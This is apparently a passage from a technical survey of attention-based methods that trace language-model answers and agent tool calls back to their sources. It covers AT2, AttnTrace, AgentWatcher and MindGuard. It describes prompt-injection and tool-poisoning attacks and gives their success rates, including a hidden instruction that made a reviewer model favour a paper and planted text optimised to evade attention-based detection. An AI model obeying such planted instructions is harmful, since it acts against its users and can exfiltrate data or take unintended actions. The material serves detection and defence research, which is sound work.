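AT2 therefore suits an operator who explains many answers from one model. For an investigator with a single incident, even 256 ablations of that one answer take far less compute than training AT2's coefficients, unless someone has already published them for the model. Cohen-Wang's software page, *AT2*, offers coefficients for a few popular models, with a separate set for each.

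### What a coefficient means

A head with a large coefficient is a good indicator of which sources matter, but it may not be the part of the model that uses them. Suppose one head copies an answer from a passage, and a second head attends to the same passage but passes on a vector close to zero. Both heads' attention weights predict the effect of removing the passage equally well, so AT2 could give the larger coefficient to either. Training can't distinguish the two heads because it removes sources rather than heads.

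The scores get their meaning from the ablations. Without the ablations, a user could not tell from Phi-3.5-mini's attention weights to rely on head 4 of layer 19. The scores also inherit the ablations' weaknesses. For example, random masking splits credit between passages that repeat the same fact.

AT2 has two other limitations, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A weighted sum of attention weights doesn't account for interactions between tokens, such as two clues that matter only together. Attention weights, like rollout scores, are also the same whichever likely next word the software picks.

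The experiments also don't establish how much of AT2's success depends on attention in particular, because they include no similar predictor trained on other features, such as the similarity between the text of a source and the decision. ContextCite tested such similarities without any training, and the similarities did worse than ablation.

Each set of coefficients applies to only one model, because heads with the same index learn different roles in different models, even when the models share a layout. Fine-tuning a model may change its heads less, but the coefficients still need retesting before anyone relies on them for the fine-tuned model.

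### The same recipe on images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies AT2's approach to models that reason about images. Its method, vStream, divides an image into regions and learns one coefficient per head, again with 2,000 examples, 32 masks each and a correlation loss. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. vStream codes kept and removed regions as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the correlation is the same because this only rescales and shifts the predictions within an example.

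The table gives averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

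Removing vStream's top five regions made the model's text 2.7 times less probable, compared with 1.3 times for the top five by average attention. vStream was about as accurate as the best of the slower methods and about 100 times faster. Results on a second model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, were almost identical, with vStream scoring 0.70 and 0.98 and average attention scoring 0.41 and 0.31.

Random scores got a linear datamodeling score of 0.31, rather than the zero one might expect, probably because they were all positive, so keeping more regions raised both the predicted and the actual value. Average attention is therefore only slightly better than random on this measure.

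Kang and colleagues also tried small neural networks in place of the linear formula, but these were no more accurate. They trained only on examples that the model answered correctly. This is a weakness because users are most likely to want an explanation when the answer is wrong, and the useful heads might differ in those cases.

### A weaker result on agent conversations

AT2's advantage was much smaller in a test by researchers at Brown University and Microsoft. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, compared attribution methods on conversations in which an assistant calls tools and uses the results several turns later. The task was to find the earlier turns that a statement came from. The table covers a single application of each method to the whole conversation. The F1 score measures how well the predicted links between turns match the reference, and source recall is the share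 of original sources found:

| Model and conversations | F1, average attention | F1, AT2 | Source recall, average attention | Source recall, AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConFETTI | 39.5 | 39.6 | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TauBench | 20.3 | 17.0 | 18.6 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ConFETTI | 39.5 | 40.7 | 34.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TauBench | 20.6 | 19.1 | 16.0 | 23.3 |

AT2 found more of the original sources than average attention did in every case, but its F1 score was about the same on ConFETTI and lower on TauBench. When the researchers applied each method repeatedly, turn by turn, AT2 scored 62.8 on TauBench with Qwen, compared with 55.0 for average attention. With Llama, AT2 scored 40.3 and average attention scored 52.5.

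These results don't contradict the original ones, because the methods were judged against a different reference. Tang and colleagues compared them with annotations of where each statement came from, rather than removing turns and measuring the effect. Other language models made the annotations, and people checked samples. An annotator would link a booking reference to the tool result that contains it, even if the attributing model relied on a later mention.

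The models used for attribution also had not written the conversations. GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench ones, and Llama and Qwen only read them. AT2's coefficients come from text that each model wrote itself, so here the models were standing in for another model on an unfamiliar kind of text. People could realistically use AT2 this way, and the results suggest that it may then lose its advantage over average attention. The study also covered only four small models, because it needed ones with ready-made coefficients.

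### Making ablation itself cheaper

AT2 is only worth training if ablation is expensive, and researchers have also found ways to make ablation cheaper. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, start from the removal of one source at a time, which takes 101 runs for 100 sentences, counting the one with the full context. AttriBoT combines several shortcuts:

- It reuses the key-value cache. Removing sentence 50 does not affect the keys and values of the 49 sentences before it.
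- It removes whole paragraphs first, keeps only the most influential ones, and then removes their sentences one by one.
- It measures the effects on a smaller proxy model from the same family, which scores the large model's answer.
- It lets the proxy discard unimportant sources and measures the rest on the large model.

For a 70-billion-parameter model and 100 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, the formulas of Liu and colleagues give these approximate savings:

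| Shortcut | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|
| Reusing the cache | 2 times |
| Paragraphs first, then the sentences of the best two | 7.7 times |
| 8-billion-parameter proxy | 8.8 times |
| 1-billion-parameter proxy | 70 times |
| 8-billion-parameter proxy keeps 20 sentences, large model rescores them | 6.6 times |

Combining shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT still matched the large model's removal scores better than earlier attribution methods did, and computed the scores 30 times faster than the model could write the answer.

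Every AttriBoT shortcut except the cache relies on an assumption. Testing paragraphs before sentences assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97, but if two paragraphs state the same fact, AttriBoT could discard both before it tests their sentences. Using a smaller proxy model assumes that it depends on the same sources as the large model. On HotpotQA, keeping the half of the sources that proxies ranked highest preserved 90% of the important ones. But a large model may have memorized a fact that a small one has to get from the context, so the proxy would overstate the passage's influence.

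At its fastest, AttriBoT takes about as much compute as AT2. If the full calculation takes about 100 passes of the large model, a 300-fold speedup reduces it to a third of a pass, while AT2 takes up to half a pass when it has to recompute the weights. AttriBoT also needs no training and no access to attention weights, which makes it the better choice for a model that changes often or has a smaller model in the same family that can serve as a good proxy. AT2 is better when the weights are already saved or no suitable proxy exists. The AT2 experiments did not include AttriBoT, so their relative accuracy is unclear.

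None of these methods guarantees a limit on the error in its scores. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* provides one for single removals. Its method fades a token gradually instead of deleting it, and writes the effect as a series of terms. One backward pass gives the main term for every token, and random combinations of tokens give estimates of the remaining terms. The method then removes, one by one, the tokens whose scores are likely to have the largest errors.

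The number of model evaluations grows with √(ln(1/*ε*))/*ε*, where *ε* is the permitted error. Ignoring a constant factor, that is about 15 evaluations for an error of 0.1 and 215 for an error of 0.01, regardless of prompt length. The guarantee holds only if the later terms of the series shrink quickly, which the researchers checked on Llama-3.2-1B. Each evaluation also takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass, so for routine use the method needs much more compute than AT2.

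## Tracing an answer to passages in a long context: AttnTrace

AT2's tests measured how well attribution scores predict the effect of removing sources. Investigators often have a narrower goal. They need to find the few passages, among 10,000 words or more, that led a model to a wrong answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI Overviews, which suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its context included a joke from Reddit. TracLLM finds such passages by removing text. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group at Pennsylvania State University, uses attention weights instead.

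In both papers, the researchers test their methods on text they planted themselves, so they know which passages to look for. They plant either instructions, hidden in a document, that tell the model which wrong answer to give, or false statements in a database from which the system retrieves texts. The documents with hidden instructions average 10,614 to 18,409 words, depending on the dataset. The researchers insert an instruction at five random places and cut the document into 100-word passages. For the false statements, the context is 50 retrieved texts, usually including all five planted ones.

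Each method returns five passages. Precision is the share of these that contain planted text, and recall is the share of all passages with planted text that are among the five. Some planted instructions cross a boundary between passages, so a document has about six passages with planted text, and recall can't reach 1.

### When removing one passage changes nothing

Removing one passage at a time works badly here because the other planted passages still lead the model to the same answer. On HotpotQA, this method had a precision of only 0.27.

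TracLLM instead adds passages to an empty context in random order and records how much each one raises the probability of the answer. Averaging a passage's effects over many orders estimates its Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit. A planted passage gets credit whenever it comes before the others.

Averaging can also make a passage's score too low. For example, the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie may depend on one passage stating that Alice is taller than Bob and another stating that Bob is taller than Charlie. Each passage has a large effect only if the other is already present. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest effects, such as the top 20%. It also scores each passage by removing only that passage and by using that passage alone, then takes the highest of the three scores.

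To save time, TracLLM scores groups of passages first. With 200 passages and five to find, it starts with eight groups of 25, keeps the five that score highest, splits each in half and scores the halves. It reaches single passages after about six rounds. Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases, one where the model gives the answer only if all of them are present and one where any one of them is enough. Even with grouping, TracLLM took 96 to 645 seconds per answer.

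TracLLM's rankings also depend on what the model already knows. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compared TracLLM's rankings for Llama-3-8B with those for a fine-tuned copy. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the overlap was 0.36, against 0.42 for ContextCite. The paper treats low overlap as a fault, although a model that has learned a fact may actually rely less on the passage that states it. This dependence should matter less for planted falsehoods, which the model is unlikely to have learned in training.

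### Two faults of average attention

Averaging attention weights takes only one run of the model, but Wang and colleagues identify two reasons why it misses planted passages. The first is that a few tokens tend to receive most of a passage's attention, such as full stops, which they suspect hold a summary of the sentence. The other tokens mostly add noise to the average.

Suppose five tokens of a 100-token planted passage each receive a weight of 0.004 and the other 95 each receive 0.0001. The passage's mean weight is about 0.0003, so an irrelevant passage whose tokens all receive 0.0004 would rank higher. Averaging only the top five tokens of each passage reverses the order, with 0.004 for the planted passage and 0.0004 for the irrelevant one.

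The second fault is dispersion, which means that several passages pushing the same answer share the weight. If *m* tokens have the same key, they have the same score and receive equal weights. Since a head's weights sum to 1, each token can get at most 1/*m*. For keys that are similar but not identical, Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the largest weight among the *m* tokens:

$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\exp\left(-\|q\|\sqrt{2m\lambda/d}\right)}$$

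Here *q* is the query, *d* is the length of the keys, and *λ* is the variance of the keys in the direction in which they differ most. If the keys are identical, *λ* is zero, so the exponential is 1 and the limit is 1/*m*.

The proof bounds the largest weight using the gap Δ between the highest and lowest scores of the *m* tokens. Each token adds at least *e*^−Δ times as much to the softmax's denominator as the highest-scoring token does, so the largest weight is at most 1/(1 + (*m* − 1)*e*^−Δ). The gap is at most √(2*m*) times the standard deviation of the scores, and that standard deviation is at most ‖*q*‖√(*λ*/*d*).

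The limit is informative only when the keys are nearly identical. If the scores can have a standard deviation of up to 0.5, the limit is 0.55 for five tokens and 0.51 for ten, but rises to 0.75 for 50. The researchers' direct measurement is better evidence of dispersion. As they replaced more clean HotpotQA texts with planted ones, keeping the context the same length, the largest weight on a planted token fell steadily.

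Dispersion alone doesn't change the ranking within a head. An extra planted token enlarges the softmax's denominator, which lowers the weights of all existing tokens by the same factor. The ranking changes when the analyst averages over heads. Suppose the planted tokens have equal scores in head 1, and the exponential of one such score equals the sum of the exponentials for the rest of the context. If head 2 ignores these tokens, the weights are:

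| Planted tokens | Weight on each in head 1 | Their total in head 1 | Average for each over both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

If head 2 always gives a clean token 0.30 and head 1 gives it almost nothing, that token averages about 0.15. It ranks below a single planted token but above each of five, even though head 1 gives the five more attention in total than it gave the one.

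### Top tokens and random subsets

AttnTrace has a remedy for each fault. It scores a passage by the average weight of its top *K* tokens, where a token's weight is already an average over layers, heads and answer tokens. It also repeats the measurement on *B* random subsets of the passages, each containing a fraction *ρ* of them. The final score of passage *s* is

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b\,:\,s \in C_b} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \mathrm{top}_K(s)} a_i^{(b)}$$

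where *C*_b is subset *b* and *a*ᵢ is the weight on token *i* when the model reads that subset followed by the original answer. If a passage has fewer than *K* tokens, the score uses all of them. The defaults are *K* = 5, *ρ* = 0.4 and *B* = 30.

With 50 passages, each run contains 20. On average, a planted passage competes with about 1.6 of the other four, and it has no competitor in about one in eight of the runs that include it.

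The formula divides by all 30 runs, not just those that include the passage. A passage appears in 12 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so its score depends partly on how many runs happen to include it. Dividing by that number instead would remove this source of noise.

Because AttnTrace subsamples the context, it doesn't use a log of the original generation. It runs the model 30 more times on shortened versions of the original context, some of which may no longer support the answer. The weights show where the model attends when it reads the answer after a shortened context. An operator with a saved log could still average the top tokens if the log keeps a weight for each token instead of a sum for each passage, but the full method requires the text and the model.

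In tests on the MuSiQue dataset with planted instructions, averaging the top *K* tokens worked best with *K* between 5 and 10. The choice of *K* mattered more when the subsets were small. With *ρ* = 0.1 and five insertions, averaging the top five tokens raised precision by 10% and recall by 7% compared with averaging 100. As the subsets grew, precision and recall rose, levelled off, and then fell when the subsets approached the full context. Using more subsets also helped until the gains levelled off.

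The precision and recall that five guesses can achieve depend on the length of the passages. With three insertions, precision was 0.91 and recall 0.69 for single-sentence passages, 0.69 and 0.93 for 100-word passages, and 0.57 and 1.00 for paragraphs.

The tokens with the highest attention weights are a poor guide when the evidence is spread over many tokens. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes answers to seconds of video, each covering hundreds of positions with small weights. The paper tests two ways of ranking the seconds against the evidence people had marked in the video, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Ranking seconds by how often they contained the position with the highest weight scored between 0.50 and 0.52, whereas ranking them by the sum of their weights reached 0.60. OmniTrace therefore sums the weights from the last third of the layers during the original generation.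 On a 7-billion-parameter model, hiding the parts it ranked highest had 77% to 96% of the effect of hiding those chosen by leave-one-out.

### Results on planted passages

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one dataset with planted instructions and one with planted false statements:

| Method | MuSiQue: precision / recall | Seconds | HotpotQA: precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
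| Gradient | 0.06 / 0.04 | 8.8 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Average attention | 0.77 / 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.1 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 / 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8.1 |

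On HotpotQA, AttnTrace found 95% of the planted passages in about 8 seconds, while TracLLM found 80% in 135 seconds. AttnTrace took about ten times as long as average attention, roughly what one would expect from 30 runs, each on 40% of the context.

AttnTrace's lead is smaller for planted instructions. A simple method that gives the model each passage alone and computes the probability of the answer did nearly as well in a fifth of the time. With another model, Qwen-2-7B, AttnTrace, TracLLM and the simple method were practically tied on all three datasets with planted instructions. AttnTrace kept a clear lead on false statements, scoring 0.99 on HotpotQA against 0.89 for TracLLM.

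AT2 beat average attention on MuSiQue but did worse on HotpotQA. Wang and colleagues suggest that dispersion also affects AT2, and that the important heads may differ from task to task.

RAGOrigin, a method for tracing false statements in retrieval systems, matched or slightly outperformed AttnTrace on these two datasets in about half the time. But it scores each passage independently, so it fails when passages have an effect only in combination. In another test, the researchers split each planted instruction into four pieces and scattered them through the context. On MuSiQue, AttnTrace found 87% of the pieces and RAGOrigin found 37%. Current models resist these attacks when the user's own instruction is present, so the researchers had to leave it out.

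These tests count every planted passage as a cause, although the model may have relied on only one or two. They therefore measure how well a method finds all the passages that could have produced the answer, which is what an investigator needs to clean up a database. Faithfulness, as measured by removing one passage at a time, is a different property. Leave-one-out does badly on these tests partly because it correctly shows that no single passage was necessary.

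In a second test, the researchers did measure the passages' effect, by removing the five that AttnTrace named and having the model answer again. With three planted instructions in each MuSiQue document, the model gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted 77% of the time before the removal and 1% after it. The passages together were therefore responsible for the wrong answers, though the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

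Wang and colleagues also tried to create planted text that would change the answer while drawing little attention. They placed it after ten clean documents and optimised up to 20 extra tokens for both goals. AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first in every successful attack. This suggests that text able to control the answer is hard to hide from attention, at least with that optimiser.

### Tracing the answers of closed models

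The researchers also used Llama-3.1-8B as a proxy model to trace answers from other models, including closed ones. With three planted instructions per document, the results on MuSiQue were:

| Model that wrote the answer | Recall | Planted answer given, before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 77% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 60% | 0% |
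| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 51% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.88 | 59% | 3% |

The last two columns are the right kind of check for a proxy, because they measure the effect on the model that gave the answer.

But this is an easy case for a proxy, because the planted instructions contained the wrong answer word for word, so a model reading that answer had an obvious match to attend to. The comparison doesn't include a simple text search for the answer, which might have found most of the same passages.

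In a harder case study, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to review it favourably, and recommended acceptance. Searching for phrases from the review might not have led to the instruction. AttnTrace, again using Llama, ranked the segment containing it first after 36 seconds. This is only one example, but it shows that the method can work when the output doesn't simply repeat the planted text.

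Wang and colleagues also traced a healthcare agent's actions to entries planted in its memory, and found 94% to 100% of those entries. Tang and colleagues point out that TracLLM and AttnTrace both treat the context as one flat input to a single generation, whereas an agent's context builds up over many turns.

### A single pass: AgentWatcher

Tracing can also help detect an attack before anyone notices a bad answer. An existing detector, DataSentinel, flagged every long context as malicious, including the clean ones. When given only the top three passages from AttnTrace, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of the attacks, depending on their type. AttnTrace takes 10 to 20 seconds per answer, which is too slow to check each action of a live agent unless it processes the subsets in parallel.

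Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, drop the subsampling and run the model once on the full context. The attribution step works as follows:

1. The program computes the average attention from the agent's action to every context token.
2. It slides a window of ten tokens over the context and finds the one with the highest average.
3. It keeps that window, the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it.
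4. It repeats the search until it has three such excerpts that don't overlap.

A second model, the monitor, then checks the excerpts, at most 630 tokens in total, for a planted instruction. Searching for concentrated weight with a small window does not require fixed passages, so a boundary is less likely to split an instruction.

A single pass does not reduce dispersion. This matters less for a detector, which has to find only one planted instruction, than for an investigator, who wants to find them all. If the agent's own model does the attribution, the weights could come from a log of the original run, but AgentWatcher uses Llama-3.1-8B as a proxy by default.

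The table shows how often planted instructions still succeeded when the same monitor received text from different attribution methods. The first three columns cover direct attacks on long documents, and the last covers AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools:

| Text given to the monitor | Code | Reports | News | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 32% | 86% | 81% | 22% |
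| The whole context | 10% | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| Chosen by average attention | 11% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Chosen by AT2 | 4% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| Chosen by AgentWatcher | 3% | 6% | 5% | 1% |

On the long documents, AgentWatcher's excerpts worked better than passages chosen by average attention. But on reports, news and AgentDojo, the monitor did as well with the whole context as with the excerpts, so most of the protection came from the monitor. For those tasks, attribution helps mainly because it shortens the monitor's input. A check still takes 8.2 seconds. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's reasoning and recommend running the check only before risky actions.

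### A stress test at 10,000 tokens

Results on planted passages depend only on which five passages score highest. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues run a stress test that measures how much of the total score goes to irrelevant text. They hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for the password. Only the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question should matter. The hit ratio is the share of all attribution that these three parts receive.

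With contexts of 10,000 tokens, the hit ratios were as follows:

| Method | What it uses | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | – | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Size of the gradient | Gradients | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Input × gradient | Gradients | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| AtMan | Effect of changing attention scores | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| TokenSHAP | Random removal of tokens | 3.7% | 3.8% |
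| TDD | Word predictions from vectors inside the model | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| AT2 | Attention weights | 5.6% | 5.0% |

All six methods gave more than 94% of their total score to irrelevant tokens. AT2, the only one that reads attention weights, did best. AtMan instead changes the attention scores and measures the effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues tested attention rollout only on contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, and did not test average attention or AttnTrace. In a 1,000-token example, much of the score AT2 gave to irrelevant tokens went to function words and punctuation.

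A ranking can be good even if the hit ratio is low. In the Mistral test, about 72 of the 10,000 tokens were relevant. With a hit ratio of 5.6%, the average relevant token scored about eight times as much as the average irrelevant one, but there were so many irrelevant tokens that their scores made up most of the total. A user who looks only at the top few passages might still find the hidden sentence.

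A second experiment in the same paper supports this. The researchers deleted the tokens with the lowest scores from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about what remained. With a tenth of the tokens left, the model answered 56.0% of the questions correctly using AT2's scores, 41.0% using gradient size as the score, and 3.6% using the same score for every token. AT2's scores were therefore very useful for choosing which tokens to keep, even though most of their total may have gone to irrelevant text.

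Zhang and colleagues propose their own method, Attention Bias Optimization. It gives each context token one number, adds that number to the token's attention scores in all heads and layers, and adjusts the numbers over 50 to 200 steps to make the answer more probable. A penalty keeps most of them small, and the numbers that remain large mark the important tokens. The method's hit ratio was 15.4% on both models, and in the deletion experiment Qwen3-14B answered 65.1% of the questions correctly. But the numbers show which tokens would make the answer more probable if they received more attention, so a passage the model had overlooked could score highly. This makes the method better suited to correcting an answer than to finding its cause.

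## Finding what guided an agent's tool call: MindGuard and AttnLocate

AttnTrace looks for planted text anywhere in a long context. An AI agent's context is more structured, with the user's request, a list of tools and their descriptions, and the results of earlier calls. The decision we want to explain is often a single tool call of a few dozen tokens. MindGuard and AttnLocate use the attention weights of that call to find the text that guided it, so they come closest to logging attention for each decision.

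### How one tool's description can steer another tool

A tool is a program that the agent's software can run for the model, for example to read a file or send an email. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and arguments, such as a file path or recipient. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context.

The model can choose only among tools described in its context. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, each server supplies the names, descriptions and parameters of its tools, and the agent's software copies them into the context. The model processes them all as one text, so a sentence in one tool's description can affect a call to another tool. Security researchers call it tool poisoning when someone plants an instruction in a tool's description.

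The planted instruction may lead the model to call a tool the request did not require, or to call the right tool with a changed argument. In both cases the tool whose description contains the instruction never runs, so it does not appear in a record of the executed calls.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases built from 353 real tools on 45 servers. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the planted instruction. They separately recorded cases where the model ignored the instruction and did what the user had asked. MindGuard's tests use these two outcomes as labels. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average, and in 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. No model refused more than 3% of the time.

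### How MindGuard scores a call

*MindGuard* describes a program that checks a call after the model has written it and before the software runs it. The request, each tool's description and each earlier tool result count as separate sources. The program works as follows:

1. It splits the call into two parts, one that runs from the start of the call to the end of the tool's name, and one that contains the argument values.
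2. It combines the attention tables of all layers into one, giving the middle layers the most weight.
3. It removes attention sinks.
4. For each source and each part of the call, it squares the remaining weights and adds them up.
5. It divides the score of each tool that the model did not call by the combined score of the user's request and the called tool. If any ratio exceeds a threshold, it flags the call and names that tool as the cause.

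The first step matters because a model that copies an argument from its context attends strongly and narrowly to the original text. Its attention is weaker and more spread out when it chooses a tool, so a single score for the whole call would mostly reflect the copying. Treating the call as one unit lowered MindGuard's average precision by 7% on Qwen3-8B.

The combined table is a weighted sum of the tables *A*^ℓ of the *L* layers:

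$$A = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell - L/2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) A^{\ell}$$

With 36 layers and *σ* = 6, for example, layer 18 gets full weight, layer 27 about a third of that, and layer 36 about 1%. *MindGuard* justifies this weighting by citing research that places most of a model's reasoning about meaning in the middle layers.

Experiments that change the model's computation give mixed support for that choice. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced each attention head's output with the same head's output for a request that needed a different tool. In Gemma 3 4B, the two heads with the largest effects were in the middle of the network. But in *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) raised the attention scores of the correct tool's description in one quarter of the layers at a time. This helped only in the last quarter, where the average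 probability of the correct tool rose from 0.67 to 0.91. Raising the scores in either of the first two quarters lowered that probability.

The sink filter first picks the 80 tokens that receive the most attention in total. A token with a high total could be a sink or could be important, so the filter also checks how evenly the attention is spread over the *m* positions it comes from. If *P*ⱼ is the share that comes from position *j*, the normalised entropy is

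$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P_j \ln P_j$$

A token's entropy is 1 if every position gives it the same weight and 0 if all the weight comes from one position. Of the 80 tokens, the filter deletes those with an entropy above 0.85. It keeps a token that receives shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 from five positions, because the entropy is 0.76.

In AgentWatcher, Wang and colleagues instead use tokens with unusually high attention, which they also call sinks, to find nearby instructions. MindGuard deletes only tokens that attract attention evenly, so the two systems differ less than the shared term suggests.

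### One call with invented weights

For a source *s* and a part *t* of the call, the score and the ratio are

$$w(s,t) = \sum_{j \in t}\sum_{i \in s} A_{ji}^2, \qquad r(s,t) = \frac{w(s,t)}{w(\text{request},t) + w(\text{called tool},t)}$$

Suppose a user asks an agent to create a folder, and the agent calls a tool that reads a file. Tool A's description contains a planted instruction, while tool B's is long and harmless. For simplicity, take a single token of the call and ignore context tokens with negligible weight:

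| Source | Tokens × weight | Sum | Sum of squares, in millionths | Ratio from sums | Ratio from squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 20 × 0.002 | 0.04 | 80 | – | – |
| Called tool | 4 × 0.010 | 0.04 | 400 | – | – |
| Tool A | 5 × 0.012 | 0.06 | 720 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Tool B | 400 × 0.0003 | 0.12 | 36 | 1.50 | 0.08 |

With plain sums and a threshold of 0.9, the program would flag the call but attribute it to tool B, whose 400 small weights add up to more than tool A's five large ones. Squaring shrinks small weights much more than large ones, so tool A ranks first. AttnTrace addresses the same problem by averaging only the weights of a passage's top tokens.

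Squaring also makes sinks more harmful. If tool B's description had one more full stop, with a weight of 0.05, its sum would rise only from 0.12 to 0.17, but its sum of squares would rise from 36 to 2,536 millionths, and its ratio would be 5.3, far above tool A's. This may explain why removing the filter hurt MindGuard more than any other change, lowering average precision by 36% on Qwen3-8B. Deleting tokens by their total attention alone, without the entropy check, also lowered it by 36% on that model.

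The score can also understate the influence of a user's request that affects the call through many words. In the example, the attention on the request has the same sum as the attention on the called tool, but the request's score is only a fifth as large because its attention is spread over more tokens. The lower score raises the ratio of every other tool.

### Detection and attribution by model

MindGuard reports tests on successful attacks from MCPTox and two kinds of harmless calls. In the harder test, the harmless calls came from contexts with a planted instruction that the model had ignored. In the easier one, they came from ToolACE, a dataset without planted instructions.

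The main measure is average precision, which is high if the attacks score above the harmless calls. Random scores would give roughly the share of attacks in the data. AUC is the probability, here in percent, that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless call, so chance is 50 whatever the mix. The last column gives how often MindGuard named the right tool, counting only the attacks it had detected:

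| Model | Attacks / harmless calls in poisoned contexts | Average precision | Average precision, clean contexts | AUC, poisoned contexts | Right tool named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68 / 744 | 93.4 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 289 / 606 | 98.1 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64 / 755 | 87.1 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 343 / 580 | 92.9 | 97.9 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
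| Phi-4, thinking | 676 / 204 | 96.8 | 98.2 | 90.8 | 95.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 87 / 571 | 81.6 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Gemma2-9B | 187 / 858 | 94.7 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 100 |

Average precision is hard to compare across models because it depends on the share of calls that were attacks. Phi-4 has the second-highest average precision in the harder test, but 77% of its calls were attacks, so random scores would have reached about 77%. Mistral has the lowest, but only 13% of its calls were attacks. Phi-4's AUC is the lowest of all the models, so MindGuard separated attacks from harmless calls better for Mistral than for Phi-4.

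In use, an operator has to pick a threshold for the ratio. For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, the choices were:

| Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms, poisoned contexts | False alarms, clean contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 30.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 91.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 87.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

When attacks are rare, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than caught attacks. If 100 of 100,000 calls were attacks, the highest threshold would catch about 87 of them and raise about 400 false alarms. With thinking turned off, the same model had no false alarms at that threshold, but the test had only 479 clean calls, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

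*MindGuard* reports that the analysis adds less than 5% to the agent's running time, or under a second, and uses no extra tokens because it reads the attention weights from the original run. A server that uses a fused attention kernel would first have to recompute those weights. The log can be small because the weight given to each layer is fixed in advance, so the logger can merge the layers immediately. For a 20-token call with 10,000 context tokens, the merged table takes 0.4 MB, while storing every head's weights would take 0.4 GB in Llama-3.1-8B. The logger must remove the sinks before it reduces the table to one sum per source.

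### AttnLocate marks the exact words

MindGuard can identify a tool whose description guided a call, but not the sentence within that description. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced AttnLocate, which marks the span of text that guided the call. AttnLocate also covers instructions hidden in the results of earlier calls, which MindGuard's ratio misses because it compares only tool descriptions.

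AttnLocate averages the weights over heads and combines the layers as MindGuard does, but centres the weighting two-thirds of the way up the network. It keeps only the weights from the final call to text from outside sources. This leaves out the model's reasoning before the call, through which an instruction may have influenced the call. It then computes a few features for each context token, including the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the weights the token received.

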